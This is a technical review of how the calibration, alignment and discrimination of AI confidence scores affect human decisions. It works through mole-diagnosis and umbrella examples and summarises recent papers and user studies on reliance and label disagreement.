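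Alignment does not imply calibration either. Like the AUROC, alignment depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by 100 would leave both alignment errors unchanged. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore aim for what they call human-aligned calibration, which requires both properties.

### Calibrating within each level of the person's confidence

One way to get both is multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups of cases. Here the cases are grouped by the doctor's own confidence. Among the moles that the AI scores at 0.6, 60% must be malignant when her confidence is low, and also when it is high.

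Multicalibration implies alignment. If the chance of malignancy equals the AI's confidence *b* at every level of the doctor's confidence *h*, then a higher *b* always means a higher chance of malignancy. With approximate multicalibration, each score can be off by up to α/2, so a comparison of two scores can be off by at most α.

To repair the example, the developer replaces each score with the frequency observed for that combination.

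| | Original score 0.4 becomes | Original score 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is low | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Doctor's confidence is high | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The alignment error is now zero. If the doctor diagnoses malignancy whenever the new score exceeds 0.5, she is right 72.5% of the time, and her policy is monotone.

For the same photograph, with an original score of 0.6, the repaired AI shows 0.75 to a doctor whose confidence is low and 0.45 to one whose confidence is high. The new score already takes the doctor's opinion into account, so she should not adjust it again, for example by averaging it with her own confidence. Under exact multicalibration, the best decision depends only on the score and her threshold. She still contributes the threshold, which reflects how she weighs the two errors, and anything she knows that her stated confidence didn't capture.

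### The binning algorithm and its data

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* describes a simple way to do this with real data, using an existing method called uniform-mass binning. The developer collects cases with a known outcome, the AI's original score and the person's confidence before she saw that score. He then separates the cases by the person's level of confidence, and for each level he:

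1. sorts the cases by the AI's original score;
2. cuts them into bins with equal numbers of cases;
3. replaces every score in a bin with the share of its cases in which the outcome occurred.

For a new case, the system looks up the person's confidence level and the bin that contains the original score. This works because each case belongs to exactly one confidence level. To also calibrate within overlapping groups, such as hospitals and age bands, the developer could use an older algorithm that repeatedly looks for a group whose average score is too far from its outcome frequency and shifts that group's scores.

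The guarantee requires a minimum number of cases at each level. With |*H*| levels, *N* bins per level and a permitted failure probability ξ, that number is

$$N\left(\frac{2\ln(2|H|N/\xi)}{\alpha^2} + 2\right)$$

The table applies this formula to three levels, ten bins and a failure probability of 5%.

| Permitted alignment error α | Bound on lost accuracy (2.5α) | Cases per level | Cases in all |
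|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 points | 3,600 | 10,700 |
| 0.10 | 25 points | 14,200 | 42,600 |
| 0.05 | 12.5 points | 56,700 | 170,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 points | 355,000 | 1.06 million |

A developer who wanted to guarantee that monotone behaviour causes a loss of at most five percentage points would need about a million cases with biopsy results, more than most clinics could collect. That is a worst-case figure, but smaller samples can still reduce the error. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) applied the algorithm to a card game, fitting it to data from 302 participants. Using fewer bins also reduces the number of cases needed, but all cases in a bin get the same score, so the AI distinguishes less well between them.

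The table is based on the assumption that "high" means the same thing whoever says it. If one doctor says "high" for about half the moles she examines and another for about a tenth of his, the pooled data can be aligned even if neither doctor's data are. Fitting each doctor separately would avoid this, but it would multiply the data needed by the number of doctors.

### The cost of asking first

A system that calibrates within levels of *h* needs to know *h*. The doctor must therefore state her confidence before she sees the AI's score, for every patient, even in obvious cases. This takes time, and her stated confidence may be a noisy version of what she believes. She could also learn that saying "low" changes the score and start experimenting with her answers. An ordinary AI that happens to be aligned doesn't need her to state her confidence, and the theorem about monotone policies applies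 to it equally.

People's confidence can also change after they work with an AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. At first, almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. The group that practised with an AI showing cautious probabilities later gave such extreme answers in fewer than 40% of cases, even after the AI was removed. The groups that saw more certain probabilities or bare labels gave extreme answers about as often as before. If our doctor became similarly cautious, she would say "high" for fewer moles, and a correction fitted to her old habits would no longer be right. The developer would have to collect new unaided judgements and refit it.

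Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the single exchange with a conversation in which the AI makes a prediction, the person responds, and the AI revises its prediction, until they agree. Their condition, "conversation calibration", resembles multicalibration within levels of *h*. It requires the AI's prediction to match the average outcome among cases with the same current AI prediction and the same last statement from the person.

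In one version, the doctor only has to name the action she currently prefers, not state a probability. The AI's predictions must be right on average for each combination of her preferred action and the action its prediction supports. If the options are "biopsy" and "leave it", there are four combinations to check.

The conversation is guaranteed to end in near-agreement, but it may take many rounds. The bound is 100 rounds for the person and the AI to accept each other's preferred actions to within 0.1 of the maximum payoff in 90% of cases. The proof also requires the person's responses to satisfy a matching calibration condition, which the binning algorithm does not require. Collina and colleagues point out that this condition is weaker than perfect rationality.

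### Learning when to trust the AI

Alignment guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but the doctor still has to find it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues study how quickly a learner can find it from experience. They measure regret, the total payoff the learner loses over *T* cases compared with someone who used the best policy from the start.

Without alignment, the learner may have to treat every combination of confidences as a separate problem. With four levels for the doctor and ten for the AI, there are forty combinations, and what she learns about a score of 0.6 may tell her nothing about 0.7. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, for any method of learning, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least of the order of

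$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$$

where |*B*| is the number of scores the AI can give. Under perfect alignment, they give an algorithm whose expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}$$

The second expression doesn't depend on the number of possible AI scores, so going from ten scores to a hundred leaves it unchanged, while the first rises by a factor of about 3.2. In both, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the average regret per case halves when the learner has seen about four times as many. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to predict an actual number of mistakes.

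Alignment helps because it reduces the problem to one threshold for each level of the doctor's confidence. At a given level, the chance of malignancy rises with the AI's score, so she should act above some score and hold back below it. The algorithm calculates how well each possible threshold would have done on all past cases at her current level, then uses the best one for the next case. A single biopsy result shows how every threshold would have done on that mole. The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the estimation error for all thresholds at once, however many there are.

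A second theorem also removes the number of human levels, |*H*|, from the regret bound, leaving order √(*T* log *T*), if the AI's possible scores form a countable set and the person has few levels relative to the number of cases. However, the explicit bound in the proof still contains the fourth root of |*H*|. This factor is only 1.4 for four levels, but if the number of levels can grow, the bound still depends on it, though more weakly.

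The algorithm can settle on the wrong policy if it assumes alignment that isn't there. In our example, when the doctor's confidence is high, the chance of malignancy falls from 0.70 to 0.45 as the AI's score rises. No threshold fits that pattern, and the best one has her diagnose malignancy at both scores. Her accuracy levels off at 70%, while a learner who treated the four combinations of confidence and score separately would be slower but would eventually reach 72.5%. The maximum alignment error limits this lasting loss of accuracy through the same bound as before.

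Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the algorithm on recorded data from two experiments with people, covering four versions of a card game and four other tasks. In seven of the eight, it had lower regret than a learner that treated every combination separately, although none of the data were perfectly aligned. Two older algorithms that also use the ordering of the AI's scores did about as well. The exception was guessing people's incomes, where the chance of the outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The algorithm relies only on that steady rise, so it can tolerate violations of alignment in how the outcome varies with the person's confidence.

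The learner in these tests was a computer program that replayed people's stated confidences and the outcomes in random order. Nobody measured whether the participants themselves learned faster with a better-aligned AI. The results show that alignment makes learning easier for a learner with a perfect record of past cases. A doctor who remembers her dramatic mistakes better than her routine successes might gain less.

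The theory also assumes that the learner sees the outcome whatever she decides. This is realistic for a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics before a laboratory culture comes back, since the result arrives either way. It doesn't hold for our doctor, who gets no biopsy result for the moles she leaves alone. If she starts out too trusting of low AI scores, she may never collect the evidence that would correct her. The lower bound can be extended to this case, but it is an open question how much alignment would help.

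### Two outcomes, two actions and monotone people

All the theorems about human alignment concern one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no decision. With three diagnoses and several treatments, there is no longer a single order from less to more confident. Moving probability from "benign" to "melanoma" could call for a different operation than moving it to "another skin cancer". Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think extending the theorems to such cases is feasible but would need new conditions on the payoffs. The conversations Collina and colleagues describe already allow many outcomes and actions, because they rely on calibration rather than on an ordering.

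The argument for alignment also depends on people behaving monotonically. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found some support for this in the card game, where the share of players who guessed "red" rose with both their own confidence and the AI's. But an average can rise steadily while some individuals ignore the AI or react against it. Alignment makes no difference to a doctor who ignores the AI. Nor would it help a doctor who had learned the whole table of outcome chances, because she could use the misaligned scores just as well.

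## What does a low error on each metric guarantee about decisions?

If an AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's, some monotone policy makes the best possible use of both. Low errors on the other metrics also limit how badly someone can decide, but each limit holds only for certain payoffs and a certain kind of user.

### What DistCE guarantees

Suppose a moderator's payoff depends on how the next reader, drawn at random, would label a comment. Let *u*(*a*, *c*), a number between 0 and 1, be her payoff from action *a* when the reader's label is *c*. If *h* is the human label distribution and *f* is the model's, her true expected payoff and the one the model implies are

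$$U_h(a) = \sum_c h_c\,u(a,c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_f(a) = \sum_c f_c\,u(a,c)$$

DistCE, written *D* below, is the amount of probability the model puts on the wrong labels. Moving that much probability between labels changes an average of numbers between 0 and 1 by at most *D*, so the two expected payoffs differ by at most *D* for every action. Now let *a*ₕ be the action that is really best and *a*_f the one that looks best according to the model. If she takes *a*_f, she loses

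$$U_h(a_h) - U_h(a_f) \;\le\; \big(U_f(a_h) + D\big) - \big(U_f(a_f) - D\big) \;\le\; 2D$$

The last step holds because *a*_f is at least as good as *a*ₕ under the model's probabilities. Her average loss over many cases is therefore at most twice the mean DistCE.

The loss can come close to this limit. If 70% of readers find a comment harmless and the model estimates 49%, DistCE is 0.21. A moderator who uses the model's estimate to match the next reader's label will pick "offensive" and be right 30% of the time instead of 70%. Her loss is 0.40, just under the limit of 0.42.

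For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, the mean DistCE of 0.22 after temperature scaling limits the average loss to 0.44 of the payoff scale. This limit is very weak, since picking the less popular answer to every yes-or-no question with a 70:30 split would lose only 0.40. It is even less useful when one mistake is much worse than the other. If leaving up an offensive comment is nine times as bad as hiding a harmless one, the limit equals the harm of about four wrongly hidden comments for every comment a moderator sees, while hiding every comment would do the harm of at most one.

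Accuracy sometimes gives a tighter limit on the loss than DistCE does. RoBERTa's top answer matched the majority label in 74% of cases, so someone who uses it to guess a random annotator's label loses at most 0.26 on average. Temperature scaling lowered the DistCE limit from 0.52 to 0.44 but didn't change any top answer, so the guesses stayed the same.

None of this applies if the payoff depends on a biopsy. If all ten doctors call a melanoma benign, a model that agrees with them has a DistCE of 0, and a doctor who trusts it can lose the whole payoff. The derivation still works if we add the crowd's own error:

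$$\text{loss} \le 2\,\big(\text{DistCE} + \text{distance from the human label distribution to the chances of each outcome}\big)$$

For the thirty moles that three in ten doctors called malignant, DistCE was 0, but the second distance was 0.10 because 20% of those moles were melanomas. A developer needs biopsy results to estimate the second distance, no matter how many doctors' labels they collect.

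### Swap regret and calibration decision loss

For calibration against outcomes, the usual guarantee concerns swap regret, which is the most someone could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Bairaktari and colleagues explain it with an umbrella. A forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the others, and both numbers are accurate. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance exceeds 50%, and gets one point for each day she chooses correctly, averages 0.80. Her swap regret is zero, because she would do worse if she left the umbrella at home whenever she took it, or took it whenever she left it at home. A forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who takes it at face value has any swap regret, whatever their payoffs.

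The same calibration error can lead to different losses for different people. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) consider forecasts of 40% and 60% on days when the true chances of rain are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because she would make the same choices with the correct probabilities. Now suppose her threshold is 40%, because getting wet is a loss of 6 and carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 4. On days with a 40% forecast, she takes the umbrella and loses 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average, but she would lose only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 without it. The error therefore adds 2 to her average loss on half of all days, or 1 per day overall, which is a sixth of the largest possible loss.

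Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest such loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. For each problem, the loss is how much the payoff would rise if the true frequencies replaced the scores. This can exceed the swap regret for that problem. The person with the 40% threshold takes her umbrella every day and would do worse if she never took it, so she has no swap regret, but she would gain by leaving it at home on the 40% days. The two measures have the same maximum over all problems, because some problems have a separate action for each score. If she carried a red umbrella at 40% and a blue one at 60%, she could swap the red one for no umbrella and still carry the blue one.

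Hu and Wu prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

The model that reports the share of doctors who say "malignant" had an ECE of 0.05 against biopsies. Calibration decision loss (CDL), the most that anyone can lose by relying on a model's predictions, is at most twice the ECE, so nobody who relies on this model loses more than 0.10. The true CDL is between 0.03 and 0.06, according to a formula that adds up only the errors on the wrong side of one threshold. The ECE limit is higher because ECE counts both of the model's errors for everyone, although they matter only to doctors whose threshold is between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8. The reliability term of the Brier score gives a looser limit of 0.14, because CDL is at most twice the square root of that term.

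### Guarantees that a developer can check

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that a forecast can be almost calibrated and still lead people to bad decisions. In its example, the forecast gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Changing each prediction by 0.01 percentage points would give a perfectly calibrated 50%, so measures based on the distance to a calibrated forecast are close to zero. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy one.

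She could have been right every day by reversing her choices, so her loss is 1, or about twice the ECE of 0.5001. (Hartline and colleagues also cite an upper limit on CDL without the factor of two, which this example contradicts.)

Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts. When the noise is much larger than 0.01 points, the forecasts for wet and dry days overlap, and a forecast near 50% means about a 50% chance of rain. For a predictor at a distance ε from calibration, the noise reduces ECE and CDL to order √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method that adjusts forecasts one at a time can guarantee a better order. Replacing all the forecasts in a batch with their average can get closer to calibration, but it gives every day the same forecast. The noise makes the umbrella carrier right about half the time instead of never, but it destroys the information that let anyone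 who knew how to read the original forecasts identify every rainy day.

The loss is also hard to estimate from data. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who treats exact scores as true probabilities and reliably approach zero for a calibrated model as the sample grows. If every case has a different score, each score has only one outcome, and that outcome is, in hindsight, the best replacement for the score. A perfectly calibrated model with scores between one third and two thirds would therefore appear to have a loss of at least 1/9, even with a million cases.

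They get around this by asking the user to round the scores before acting on them. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), works as follows:

1. It rounds each score randomly up or down to a grid, with the odds chosen so that the average stays the same.
2. It calculates roughly the CDL of the rounded scores, allowing for rounding error.
3. It picks the grid whose spacing is about as large as the measured loss.

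A user who rounds scores in the same way has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL. If the SCDL is 0.05, she would round to multiples of 1/32, and her swap regret would be at most 0.20. A score of 0.31 would become 0.3125 in 92% of cases and 0.281 in the rest, so a doctor with a 30% treatment threshold would treat some patients with that score and not others. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down also works, although the measure can then jump when scores change slightly.

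With *T* cases, the error in estimating SCDL for a calibrated model is at most of the order of log *T* / √*T*, compared with 1/∛*T* for ordinary ECE with a suitable number of bins. Because of the logarithm, SCDL's bound is smaller only above about twenty million cases, ignoring constants. For 10,000 cases, the same calculation gives 0.09 for SCDL and 0.05 for ECE. The best evidence for using SCDL on ordinary datasets is therefore experimental. In Bairaktari and colleagues' tests, it varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

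All these guarantees assume that the user relies only on the prediction and chooses the best action given that prediction. The perfectly calibrated AI in the previous section had a CDL of 0, but the doctor could still do better by combining its scores with her own confidence. The guarantees also fail for a doctor who biopsies only moles scored 0.5 or higher, even though she thinks a 25% risk justifies a biopsy.

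### Zero error without information

A constant score equal to the base rate has no calibration error, as the first section showed. It also has no alignment error if the outcome is more common when the person is more confident. The next table shows what this means for our doctor when she takes each score at face value for the hundred moles. She biopsies any mole with a risk of at least 25% and considers a missed melanoma as bad as three needless biopsies.

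| Score she sees | ECE against biopsies | Biopsies | Needless | Melanomas missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Share of doctors who say malignant | 0.05 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| The same shares, recalibrated to biopsies | 0 | 20 | 6 | 11 | 39 |

The constant score leads to the largest loss, yet she has no swap regret with it, because biopsying nobody would also cost her 75.

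A developer could meet this guarantee and still steer users toward actions that benefit the developer. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who chooses predictions to influence other people's actions, such as an electricity company that wants its customers to save power. The predictions must be right on average among the cases that lead a user to the same action, which ensures that she has no swap regret. Many predictors meet this requirement, and the paper's algorithm finds one that is nearly the best for the sender. A clinic that earned money from each biopsy could show our doctor 0.25 for every mole and pass any calibration audit.

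### What a score adds to what someone already knows

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by what an ideal user could do with it. Let *R*(*V*) be the expected payoff of someone who sees a signal *V*, knows exactly how it relates to the outcome, and chooses the best action. The value of the signal is

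$$R(V) - R(\text{no signal})$$

In the table above, an ideal user's loss, measured in needless biopsies, is 75 without a signal and 39 with the doctors' share, so the signal can reduce the loss by 36. Our doctor takes the signal at face value and reduces her loss by 30. She misses the other 6 because of miscalibration, and would gain them if she learned to read 0.3 as 0.2.

A signal can be valuable on its own and still be useless to a particular person. To measure what an AI adds, Guo and colleagues compare an ideal user who sees the person's own decision *H* and the AI's score with one who sees only the person's decision:

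$$R(H \text{ and AI}) - R(H)$$

If our doctor already knows how her colleagues would vote, a model that copies their votes perfectly adds nothing, because *R* is the same with and without it. An AI can also add more to what the doctor already knows than it is worth on its own. In the previous section's example, the AI alone raised accuracy by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, but adding it to the doctor's confidence raised accuracy by 15 points, from 57.5% to 72.5%. In an extreme case, a patient has a disease if and only if exactly one of two tests is positive. Each test alone may then reveal nothing about the disease, even though the two together determine the diagnosis. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore warns that better results on AI benchmarks show only that a model's answers have become more valuable on their own.

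A developer can estimate the added value without showing anyone the AI's scores. This requires cases with a known outcome, an AI score and a person's unaided decision. The developer trains one model to predict the outcome from the person's decision and another to predict it from the decision and the score together, then compares the payoffs from acting on each model's predictions. The estimates depend on the quality of these two models, and Guo and colleagues advise checking the models for overfitting and calibration.

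They tried this on chest X-rays, with blood tests as the outcome. All five image models added information to radiologists' written reports, and the reports added information to every model. They also built two models that predicted house prices about equally well, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. But one of them, which used features that people could not interpret, added roughly twice as much information to people's own guesses as the other did. In an experiment, it reduced people's errors only slightly more than the other model.

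### Separating information from its use

People may fail to use the information that a score contains. A doctor who follows an AI that has a 90% chance of being right makes a sensible choice, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, but that standard judges the doctor's choice with hindsight.

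*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a benchmark based on what the person could have known. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 photographs of moles, 50 clear and 50 blurred. The AI is right on 90% of the clear photographs and 30% of the blurred ones, and the doctor is right on the rest. She follows the AI on 40 clear photographs and 30 blurred ones.

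| How she chooses between her answer and the AI's | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI, the better of the two alone | 60 |
| Follows it on all the clear photographs only | 80 |
| Follows it 70 times, in the best cases for doing so | 72 |
| What she actually does | 60 |

An ideal user would get 20 more diagnoses right than the doctor or the AI alone, whichever is better, but our doctor gains none. She loses 8 of the 20 because she follows the AI 70 times instead of 50, and the other 12 because she follows it on the wrong moles. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. Discrimination here means the person's ability to tell when the AI is more likely to be right, which may be poor even if the AI's confidence discriminates well.

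The two losses need different remedies. Telling the doctor to trust the AI less could recover at most the 8, while recovering the 12 requires helping her distinguish the moles, for example with a confidence score for each one. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI too often, but that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews, they found that even an ideal user would have done little better than the AI alone.

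The size of the gap depends on how researchers estimate the ideal user's performance. If every case is unique, an ideal user fitted to the data knows in hindsight which answer was right each time. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases. The framework assumes the person must choose one of the two answers, so an answer that combines both earns no credit.

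### Decisions without a right answer

The value of information depends on a payoff, and for some decisions there is no outcome anyone can check to determine that payoff. When a platform hides a comment as offensive, no later test can show whether it was right, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis. The platform could count the decision as good if a random person agrees with it, if the people the comment affects agree with it, or if it matches the platform's own considered view of what its rules mean.

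The DistCE limit applies directly if the standard is agreement with a random person, but it can become useless if the standard is agreement with those affected. Suppose a hundred people label a comment about an ethnic group, and ten of them belong to that group. Eight of the ten find it offensive, and so do twelve of the other ninety. A model that reports 20% has a DistCE of 0 for the whole crowd but is off by 0.60 for the group. The limit for the group is twice 0.60, which is more than the whole payoff scale, so the low DistCE guarantees nothing about decisions that group members would accept. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) similarly criticises accuracy against majority labels, which can be high even when a model serves marginalised users badly.

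*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) proposes calibrating a model separately for people with different values. Parappan and Henao group labels by the reasons annotators gave, by a psychologist's list of ten basic values, or by annotators' backgrounds, then train the model to match each group's labels. They report better calibration within groups than existing methods achieved. When the groups come from written reasons, the model needs a reason for each new case to identify which group's view applies. Someone's reason for a label may also reveal the label, which would make the task easier than in practice.

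Collecting enough labels from the people affected is hard too. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) accounts for both the annotator's group and the group that a post targets. The dataset covered seven racial groups, but three had so few combinations of annotator and target that the researchers left them out. A crowd average is least accurate for groups with few annotators, but separate estimates for those groups are also the least reliable.

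The platform's considered view raises another problem, because one person may find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" fits a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" fits, and 30% think either is reasonable. If raters must pick one label and the last group splits evenly, 35% will pick "toxic". If they can tick every reasonable label, 50% will tick "toxic" and 80% "not toxic".

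A platform might want to hide any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. It would hide this one but keep a comment that 35% of raters firmly consider toxic and the rest firmly consider harmless, although the forced choices are 35:65 in both cases. The platform can't distinguish the two kinds of comment using a model with a DistCE of 0 against forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of forced choices can recover the difference unless the instructions cover such cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both labels reasonable. They recommend collecting every label a rater finds reasonable and letting whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat the ambiguous cases.

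One study tested eight commercial language models as substitutes for human raters on eleven tasks. Selecting a model by its agreement with raters' forced choices could yield one that performed 30% worse than the model selected by the study's own method. For toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on agreement with forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second to last, but Mistral Small was better at reproducing the decisions that people's full sets of labels would lead to.

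The toxicity dataset contains only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The result depends on that assumption. In an early version of their analysis, Claude led for decisions with a 50% cutoff if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small led if it was 30% or more. The reversal shows that the choice of question can matter as much as the choice of metric, but determining which model is better would require asking people which labels they find reasonable.

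### The metrics compared

In this table, "loss" is the expected payoff someone gives up, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limits based on ECE apply to someone who acts on the same rounded scores the developer used to calculate ECE.

| Metric | Data needed | What it captures | What it guarantees | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | One agreed label per case | Whether confidence matches how often the top answer is the majority label | Loss of at most 2 × ECE in accepting or rejecting the top answer, if the majority label sets the payoff | How far people disagree |
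| Random-annotator ECE | One label per case from a randomly assigned annotator | Whether confidence matches how often a random person agrees | The same limit, if a random person's label sets the payoff | Which cases people dispute |
| DistCE | Many labels per case | Distance from the human label distribution, case by case | Loss of at most 2 × mean DistCE, if a random person's label sets the payoff | Whether the crowd is right, or what a minority thinks |
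| ECE against outcomes | Outcomes | Average gap between scores and outcome frequencies | Loss of at most 2 × ECE for someone who has only the score | Whether the score is informative |
| Calibration decision loss | Outcomes, with many cases for each score | Largest loss from taking scores at face value | Loss of at most the CDL for someone who has only the score | Whether the score is informative |
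| SCDL | Outcomes | Roughly the same loss for rounded scores | Swap regret of at most 4 × SCDL for someone who rounds first | Whether the score is informative |
| Maximum alignment error | Outcomes and people's unaided confidence | Largest fall in the chance of the outcome when neither confidence falls | If the error is low, some monotone policy is close to the best | Whether the AI adds information, or whether people find that policy |
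| Added value of information | Outcomes and people's unaided decisions | What an ideal user gains from the AI beyond the person's decision | Nothing about real users | How much of the gain people achieve |
| Reliance benchmark | Outcomes, with people's decisions before and after seeing the AI | Whether people follow the AI too often, too seldom or in the wrong cases | Nothing about future decisions | Whether a different display would help |

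## How do people use confidence that is calibrated to the facts?

The limits in the previous section apply to someone who reads each score correctly and then picks the best action. In practice, people see a number or a phrase next to the AI's answer and must decide how much weight to give it. They follow the AI's advice more often when its confidence is high. Whether that helps them depends on how much more often the AI is right when its confidence is high, and on whether they have a better answer of their own when it is low.

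### Logic puzzles with scripted advice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a large benefit from "well-calibrated" confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer marked as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%). People working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

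Fregosi and colleagues called an item "calibrated" if the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight items were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five came with medium confidence. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated items (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

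When people first got a puzzle wrong and the AI gave the right answer, they usually switched to it if the AI's confidence was high but kept their own answer if it was low. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they usually kept their answer, though they switched more often if the AI's confidence was high. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). The difference between calibrated and miscalibrated items was much smaller (2.21 against 2.09).

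### A single answer cannot be calibrated

These results are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem, because calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than of each answer. When a perfectly calibrated AI is 80% confident, it gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would count those 20 as miscalibrated.

The next table shows four imaginary AIs that each answer a hundred puzzles and get half of them right. The AUROC here compares right answers with wrong ones, instead of malignant moles with benign ones.

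| How the AI assigns confidence | ECE | AUROC | Items that would count as "calibrated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | None, since all are medium |
| 80% for fifty answers, 40 of them right; 20% for the rest, 10 of them right | 0 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 80% for every right answer, 20% for every wrong one | 0.20 | 1 | 100 |
| 80% for every wrong answer, 20% for every right one | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

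The calibrated items in the experiment resemble the third AI and the miscalibrated items the fourth. The study therefore compared perfect discrimination with perfectly reversed discrimination, and a real AI would fall between the two. If the gains of 20 points on calibrated items and 2 points on miscalibrated items carried over, the second AI would raise people's accuracy by roughly 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 ≈ 16 points. An AI that assigned its 80% and 20% scores at random would raise it by about 11. The difference of about 5 points is a more realistic estimate of the benefit of informative confidence than the 18-point difference between the two sets of items.

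No participant used a calibrated AI throughout the experiment, either. The AI's high or low confidence matched the correctness of its advice on only 8 of 15 puzzles, and every participant saw matched and mismatched puzzles in the same order. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment shows that people act on an AI's confidence, which can help or hurt them, but it can't show whether recalibrating a model would help. On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling changes the scores but not which answers have the highest confidence, so it doesn't change discrimination.

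### Varying discrimination directly

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set out to test discrimination. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own answer and rating. They learned the correct answer after each of the hundred trials.

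Each participant worked with one of five AIs. Four were right 66% of the time and differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The fifth was right only 55% of the time, about as often as people working alone, but its confidence separated the two almost perfectly.

Li and Steyvers also derived a formula for the accuracy of an ideal user, who knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level and follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. The third column shows the formula's result for a user whose own chance of being right is 55% on every animation.

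| AI's accuracy | AUROC | Ideal user | Participants after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised people's accuracy by 11 points, even though the AI got no more answers right. Participants came fairly close to the ideal user and twice did slightly better, which was possible because they could also tell that some animations were easier for them than others. The AI that was 55% accurate helped people more than any of the 66% accurate AIs except the one with equally good discrimination. A hospital that chose between these AIs by accuracy alone could easily pick one that helps people less.

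With only 21 to 23 people per AI, the exact figures are uncertain. The task was also favourable because Li and Steyvers set the AI's accuracy and confidence themselves, so its errors were presumably no more likely on the animations that people found hard.

### When people have nothing better to fall back on

Real AIs and people often struggle with the same cases, and an early experiment shows what can happen when they do. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI whose confidence closely matched its accuracy.

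Without seeing confidence scores, people were about equally willing to adopt the AI's answer whatever its confidence. With the scores, they adopted it more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

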